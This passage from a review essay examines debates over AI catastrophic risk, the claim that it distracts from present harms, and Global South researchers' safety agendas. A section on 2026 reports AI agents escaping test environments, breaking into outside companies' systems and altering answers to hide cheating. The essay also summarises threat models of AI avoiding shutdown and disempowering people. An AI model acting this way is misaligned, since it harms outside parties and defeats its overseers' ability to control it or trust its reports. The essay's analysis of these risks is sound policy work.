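One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm lower. The difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi describe the findings on impact as mixed, which is more cautious than the title of their article.

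These experiments are strong evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. However, they measured the effect of reading a few short texts once, and people who rate dangers on a scale can give all of them a high score. A minister with one adviser on AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly finds that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. None of the experiments took place in Kenya or Brazil.

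Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that want to influence the public, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. If the fear of extinction distracts anyone, it is most likely to distract officials and funders, who can act on it without a mass movement.

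Silva and Oduro offer some evidence about institutions. They point out that the risk frameworks companies promised at the Seoul summit mostly cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. When a model crosses a threshold for one of these risks, the company has to add safeguards or stop. Most of the frameworks have no such threshold for racial discrimination. Among those they discuss, the exceptions are NVIDIA's and Cohere's, and under NVIDIA's an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale".

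This is the best evidence that the definition of risk has consequences, because the definition determines when a company must act. But the evidence does not show that concern about weapons displaced thresholds for discrimination. That would require evidence that the companies would have adopted such thresholds if nobody had been worried about weapons. They may have preferred to leave discrimination to the courts regardless.

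Safety papers do not seem to have displaced ethics papers in published research. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers overtook ethics papers, but ethics papers still made up a larger share of papers at the ten conferences in 2025 than in 2020, so both must have gained share from other subjects. Funding may have followed a different pattern, which the count does not measure.

European politicians have listened to warnings about extinction, but they have also legislated on present harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the president of the European Commission repeated one such warning to the European Parliament in 2023. A year later the Commission chose Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act, which the code supports, also has rules on biometric surveillance and on AI in hiring and policing.

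The argument has even less support at the UN, since neither the General Assembly's texts on AI nor the G77's statements explicitly mention loss of control. Until the Security Council heard from the laboratories' chief executives in September 2026, a complaint that catastrophic risk was crowding out development would have fitted the early summits much better than the Assembly. Delegates' time is limited, so a new round of emergency meetings could make the complaint more applicable to the UN.

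### What changed in 2026

Much of the distraction argument's appeal came from contrasting real harms now with imaginary ones later. Singh and Vale wrote of "far-off AI apocalypses" in 2021. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". At that time, nobody had seen an AI system leave a test environment and attack another company.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a software library that programmers around the world use. Anthropic reported four cases in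 which its Claude models had reached outside companies' real systems during similar tests.

Bengio, who described the summer's events to the Security Council, said that agents had also changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the behaviour. Independent validation is an important reply to the argument about who gains from talk of extinction. Hugging Face, the victim in July, had its own record of what happened, so the evidence did not depend on OpenAI's wish to make its product sound powerful.

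These events show that loss of control is more than a thought experiment, and they make it harder to separate present harm from future risk. In 2023, Mitchell objected to people who ignored "active harms". She could now count a break-in by AI agents among those harms, which she could not have done then.

The events do not show that extinction is likely. The agents attacked computers, people found out, and nobody has reported that the agents tried to keep their operators from ever regaining control. A system would have to be far more capable to defeat every attempt to stop it, and researchers still disagree about how soon such a system might exist. Richards and colleagues could say that the checkpoints worked, since Hugging Face reconstructed the attack. But they worked after five days of unauthorised activity, and a more capable system might need less time.

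Precautions can be justified even if the evidence doesn't show that extinction is likely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, applies the familiar risk management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The survey is several years old and records only opinions, but a 5 percent chance of a disaster that severe would be too high to ignore.

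The principle is less helpful for deciding how much of a budget to spend. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, once said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true if extinction happens, but if it doesn't, people will still live with whatever was done about wages, discrimination and polluted rivers. Even a considerable risk of extinction therefore cannot make those issues unimportant.

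Poorer governments face less conflict between guarding against catastrophic risk and meeting present needs than the argument over distraction implies. The companies that build AI agents can pay to contain them, and a ministry in Lusaka can support a rule requiring this without cutting its own budget. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), among other works, calls for African countries to take part in that effort. The ministry would face a trade-off over its own defences, because the money for specialists who could protect a hospital's computers from a runaway agent could also pay for nurses.

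## Which Global South researchers accept catastrophic risk, and on what terms?

Some researchers, most of them African, agree with decolonial scholars that a few companies and countries hold too much power over AI, and treat this as a reason to take catastrophic risk more seriously. A country with no say in how a company builds a dangerous system could still suffer if the system goes wrong. These researchers disagree about how much "safety" should focus on extinction rather than on harms such as wrongly refused loans.

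### Why care about AI that other countries build?

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives six reasons why governments that are unlikely to build advanced AI should worry about it. It defines "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper, and three of its five authors have worked for the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group on AI safety.

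Their economic argument starts with the cheap labour that many poorer countries sell through factories and call centres. If a machine does the work for less, a company in Chicago no longer has a reason to send it to Manila. Abungu and colleagues cite economists who expect poorer countries' terms of trade to worsen as a result. Prebisch made the same complaint about commodities in 1950.

Abungu and colleagues also expect more destructive wars. Autonomous weapons make it politically easier to start a war, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. Some analysts doubt that armed groups in poor countries could obtain such weapons, but Abungu and colleagues think they could, because prices fall and foreign powers often arm one side, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have allegedly done in Sudan.

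Autocrats could benefit in a similar way. A ruler who orders a massacre needs soldiers willing to carry it out, and some may refuse or turn on him. Controllable AI weapons would reduce that risk. Many of these countries have a recent history of dictatorship, and their courts and civil society may be too weak to resist.

The argument about manipulation is less convincing. Abungu and colleagues infer that people in the Global South will be easier to manipulate because they have high trust in technology and lower levels of education. But people can trust a useful product without being gullible, and educated people in rich countries also confide in chatbots. The argument also comes close to stereotyping people in the Global South as not understanding technology, which is one of the problems Radiya-Dixit and Christin found with the term "Global South".

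Abungu and colleagues draw directly on decolonial studies when they discuss culture. Developers train models mostly on Western text and then adjust them using human ratings or written principles, which also carry cultural assumptions. One study they cite compares two OpenAI models and attributes a shift towards more secular values to training on human ratings. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would change a model's basic moral values.

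Their last argument is about loss of control. Developers reward a system for behaviour that looks good, but the reward may not capture what they want, and human raters sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. A capable system could therefore learn the wrong goals. It might then avoid shutdown, gather resources and disempower people who could interfere, with consequences up to human extinction. Abungu and colleagues consider mass death in the South especially unjust if the technology was developed in the North and mainly benefited people there. They add that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in many Southern traditions.

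Someone could accept the first five arguments and still doubt the last, because the first five mostly describe familiar harms that stronger AI would make worse. In 2024 the paper's evidence of misbehaviour included an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are much better evidence that developers can lose control of their systems.

Abungu and colleagues doubted that national laws could keep these dangers out, because people could use a virtual private network to reach a banned chatbot, and the data centres that run it might be abroad. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had investigated the use of AI in its society. That seems too strong, because in July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and lifted the order only after Meta agreed to changes.

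Because national laws are weak, they want governments to act while companies are still developing highly capable AI. They recommend expert groups dedicated to studying it, national and regional policies on its risks, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments.

### What could apparent bystanders do?

A coalition needs bargaining power, and Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had already argued in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* that some Southern countries have more influence than they seem to. The three, all members of ILINA, objected that research on preventing an AI catastrophe dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe.

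They also argue that data sovereignty laws might one day force foreign companies to train models in India, which had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. The government could require anyone using large computers to report big training runs, and to pause a run if the model showed both significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. A policy that India defends on grounds of sovereignty could therefore also give it a role in AI safety.

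Abungu and colleagues also address open models, which developers release for others to download and modify. A firm in India or Singapore could turn one into a more dangerous system. They propose risk assessments and built-in monitoring for modified models about as capable as the leading ones, and government approval before release if the risk from such a model is severe or very uncertain. They concede that this needs well-funded and efficient agencies, which most Southern countries lack.

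They also argue that countries where people rate AI answers could have influence as long as developers depend on human ratings to make models safer. This is probably the weakest source of influence, because a client can end a contract quickly, as Meta's withdrawal from Sama in Nairobi showed, and developers can replace some human ratings with AI-generated ones.

Diplomacy is more promising, because Southern coalitions have changed global rules before. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India insisted that rich countries carry more of the burden, and the final agreement says they should take the lead in cutting emissions. African and other developing countries also pushed for the 2001 declaration on patents and public health. But in both cases the coalition won lighter obligations for its own members, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would require stricter rules. Southern governments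 might still support such rules if foreign companies bore most of the cost.

Abungu and colleagues feared that Southern governments would come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, and so support weak international rules and relax their own privacy and labour laws. The G77 has since called AI a development issue, but it has also rejected purely voluntary approaches, so it has not clearly chosen growth over safety.

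### An African definition of safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* brings the two camps together. Its 25 authors include Abungu and Adan from the ILINA papers, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, and Rachel Adams, who wrote *The New Empire of AI*. The paper refers to "neo-colonial tech giants" but still treats the risks of the most advanced models as universal.

They define AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of those models. They sort these risks into the International AI Safety Report's three categories but do not rank them. The categories are malicious use, such as election deepfakes and voice-cloning scams; malfunction, such as unreliable medical tools; and systemic harm, such as lost outsourcing jobs and electronic waste.

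The agenda says little about existential risk after the definition. One heading mentions "loss of control", but the text beneath it is about autonomous drones, private military contractors and armed groups that might seize AI weapons. In those cases the wrong people control the system, whereas safety researchers usually use the phrase for systems that nobody controls. The agenda therefore accepts existential risk in principle but concentrates on harms that people cause with AI or that follow from its ordinary use.

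The paper's evidence on government activity comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, an international survey that Adams helped to write. Only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and only Kenya had all three of government policies, government action and work by non-state groups. The data ends in November 2023, so it excludes later steps such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

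Africa also lacks computing power, with less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers. The agenda calls the resulting dependence "a new form of digital colonialism" and says the shortage makes it hard for African groups to run complex tests on advanced models. More computing power would help with both problems.

They propose five measures:

- a human rights approach to AI safety
- an African AI Safety Institute
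- public education about AI and its risks
- an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The forum would have an initial mandate of at least ten years, publish an annual report and bargain collectively with technology companies. That could give African governments more influence than each would have alone. The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, and alert the authorities as well as journalists and communities. A government that spies on its opponents might welcome a tool that monitors political messages, and the same paper describes activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

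### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, wrote about the first Global Dialogue later that month. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), she distinguishes "model risks" from "deployment risks". Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help with a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether people can challenge the result.

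Orembo says worries about the most advanced models are legitimate and deserve serious attention. But she objects that a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still cause harm in a country with different languages and weaker institutions. She cites the Scientific Panel's finding that AI systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A hospital with many bilingual staff might catch that mistake, but a rural clinic that relies on the translation might not.

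The same reasoning applies to regulation. A company's transparency report can protect people if a journalist reads it, a regulator investigates and a court can order compensation. Without these checks, the same report could have no effect. Orembo argues that many safety proposals assume the checks are in place.

The two kinds of risk overlap more than her terms suggest. If a model refuses in English to explain how to make a weapon but complies in Hausa, both its abilities and its deployment contribute to the danger. OpenAI's agents also harmed an outside company by escaping from a test environment, before anyone had deployed them in the usual sense. The distinction is more useful for deciding what to test than for classifying every harm.

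Orembo also calls deployment risks "existential" because of their "slow violence". Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and welfare systems with no right of appeal. These can ruin a person's life, but the word "existential" has the same problem here as in Singh and Vale's essay, and her argument doesn't depend on it.

She proposes a regional testing institute that would work through the African Union and share scarce experts, because she does not think each of Africa's 54 countries can build its own. Civil-society groups would contribute because they often hear about harm before officials do. The institute would still need access to the models, which existing institutes mostly get through voluntary arrangements with companies, and it might have less bargaining power than Britain's.

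### Does accumulative risk join the two agendas?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, offers a possible way to connect concerns about smaller harms with concerns about catastrophic risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive route to catastrophe from an accumulative one. In the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes extinction or permanent collapse through a sudden, large-scale event. In the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

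Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though no single AI system set out to destroy humanity.

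Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does more than rename social harm. She keeps the usual meaning of an existential outcome, extinction or unrecoverable decline, and adds another way to reach it, whereas Singh and Vale changed what counts as one. Her hypothesis also makes a causal claim, which she proposes examining with computer simulations.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing the spread of Covid-19. Covid showed that a shock can travel quickly, but the world economy recovered, and the same connections also deliver vaccines and food. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but does not estimate the probability of either.

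A decolonial scholar might also object that, in this theory, a social harm matters to existential risk only if it helps to cause collapse. A labeller in Nairobi who earns less than $2 an hour has a complaint even if her low pay never destabilises anything. The theory might even direct attention towards the Global North, because a failure in New York's financial markets would probably spread further than one in Bamako's.

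Kasirzadeh therefore gives safety researchers a good reason to study surveillance, disinformation and unemployment, but it is not the decolonial scholars' reason, which is that these things are wronging people now. Her governance proposals also keep the two routes partly separate. She wants centralised international control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. A regional institute like Orembo's could belong to that network.

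### Whose agenda is it, and who pays?

Png's warning about participation without power applies to this work too. Southern researchers may gain a place in safety research by working on problems that Northern institutions have already chosen. Some of the 2023 ILINA paper supports this concern. Abungu and colleagues wanted to ensure that Southern countries "are not weak links for AI safety". They suggested that governments cooperate closely with any American or international regulator of large training runs. They also proposed training conferences for Southern officials and advocacy to convince policymakers of the danger.

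Northern money and institutions are involved. CIGI has received support from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, the businessman Jim Balsillie. The CIGI paper does not name ILINA's funders, but it lists Abungu as an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AI4D, a research programme on AI and development, hosts *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, whose co-authors include an employee of a Canadian government agency that funds research in developing countries.

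Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* lists speakers from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation at the network's launch, alongside Kenya's technology envoy and the director of an African-language research hub.

None of this shows that a funder chose the conclusions. Few readers would dismiss *Decolonial AI* because of its authors' ties to DeepMind. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues also argued against the priorities of their own field. They called Open Philanthropy the field's leading grant-maker by far, and complained that it was looking for policy staff who specialised in the United States, the EU, Britain and China.

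The work has also become less focused on how the South can help everyone else. The CIGI paper begins with what advanced AI could do to people in the South, then covers how their governments could influence its development.

A Southern government that boycotts safety talks would remain dependent, because it would still import systems built to foreign standards. Timcke (2024), in *Towards Tech Self-Determination*, points out that Africa imports almost all of its digital technology and that foreign technical standards act as "shadow regulation". Timcke therefore presents an African safety institute as a means of self-determination. *New Global Governance Window* similarly treats exclusion from making the rules as a form of "unfreedom".

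The reply is convincing about the danger, which does not depend on who pays for the research, but less so about power. A better test of whether Southern researchers set the agenda is whether they change what companies and institutes measure. There has been some movement on this. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue*, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments aim to expand evidence on how advanced models perform in the Global South, but the center wants stronger implementation.

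### What both camps want

Both camps distrust voluntary promises. Sequera Buzarquis's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, calls existing rules "insufficient and non-binding". The civil-society statement published by CIPESA condemns the "unbridled impunity" of powerful corporations. ILINA's researchers want high penalties for companies that fail to report large training runs. A single law could cover all these concerns, although its supporters would be worried about different harms.

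| Issue | Critics of AI colonialism | Researchers worried about catastrophe | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Check how systems treat people in practice | Check models for dangerous abilities | Yes, but they compete for staff |
| Liability | A binding treaty on transnational companies | Penalties for hiding large training runs | Yes |
| Concentrated power | Public computing and less dependence on a few firms | Close oversight of the leading developers | Partly, since a few firms are easier to oversee |
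| Southern role in testing | A share of decisions and resources | Local testing and research | Yes, if funding and access follow |
| Open models | Software that anyone can study and change | Risk checks, and sometimes approval, before release | Not for the most capable models |

The conflict over open models is the hardest to settle. Kwet sees open software as a way out of dependence, and Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* describes proposals to use open access to help poorer countries take part in safety work. A start-up in Lagos could adapt an open model to Yoruba without an American company's permission, but a criminal group could remove the safeguards from the same model, and its developer could not recall the copies. ILINA's proposal narrows the conflict because it would restrict only modified models about as capable as the leading ones,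 though the start-up might most want to use one of those.

The distraction argument also applies to staffing. A regional institute with ten testers would have to choose between checking a medical chatbot and checking whether a new model helps people make weapons. Some work would serve both purposes. Testers who speak Hausa could ask the same model about malaria treatment and nerve agents, and report where its answers were more dangerous than in English.
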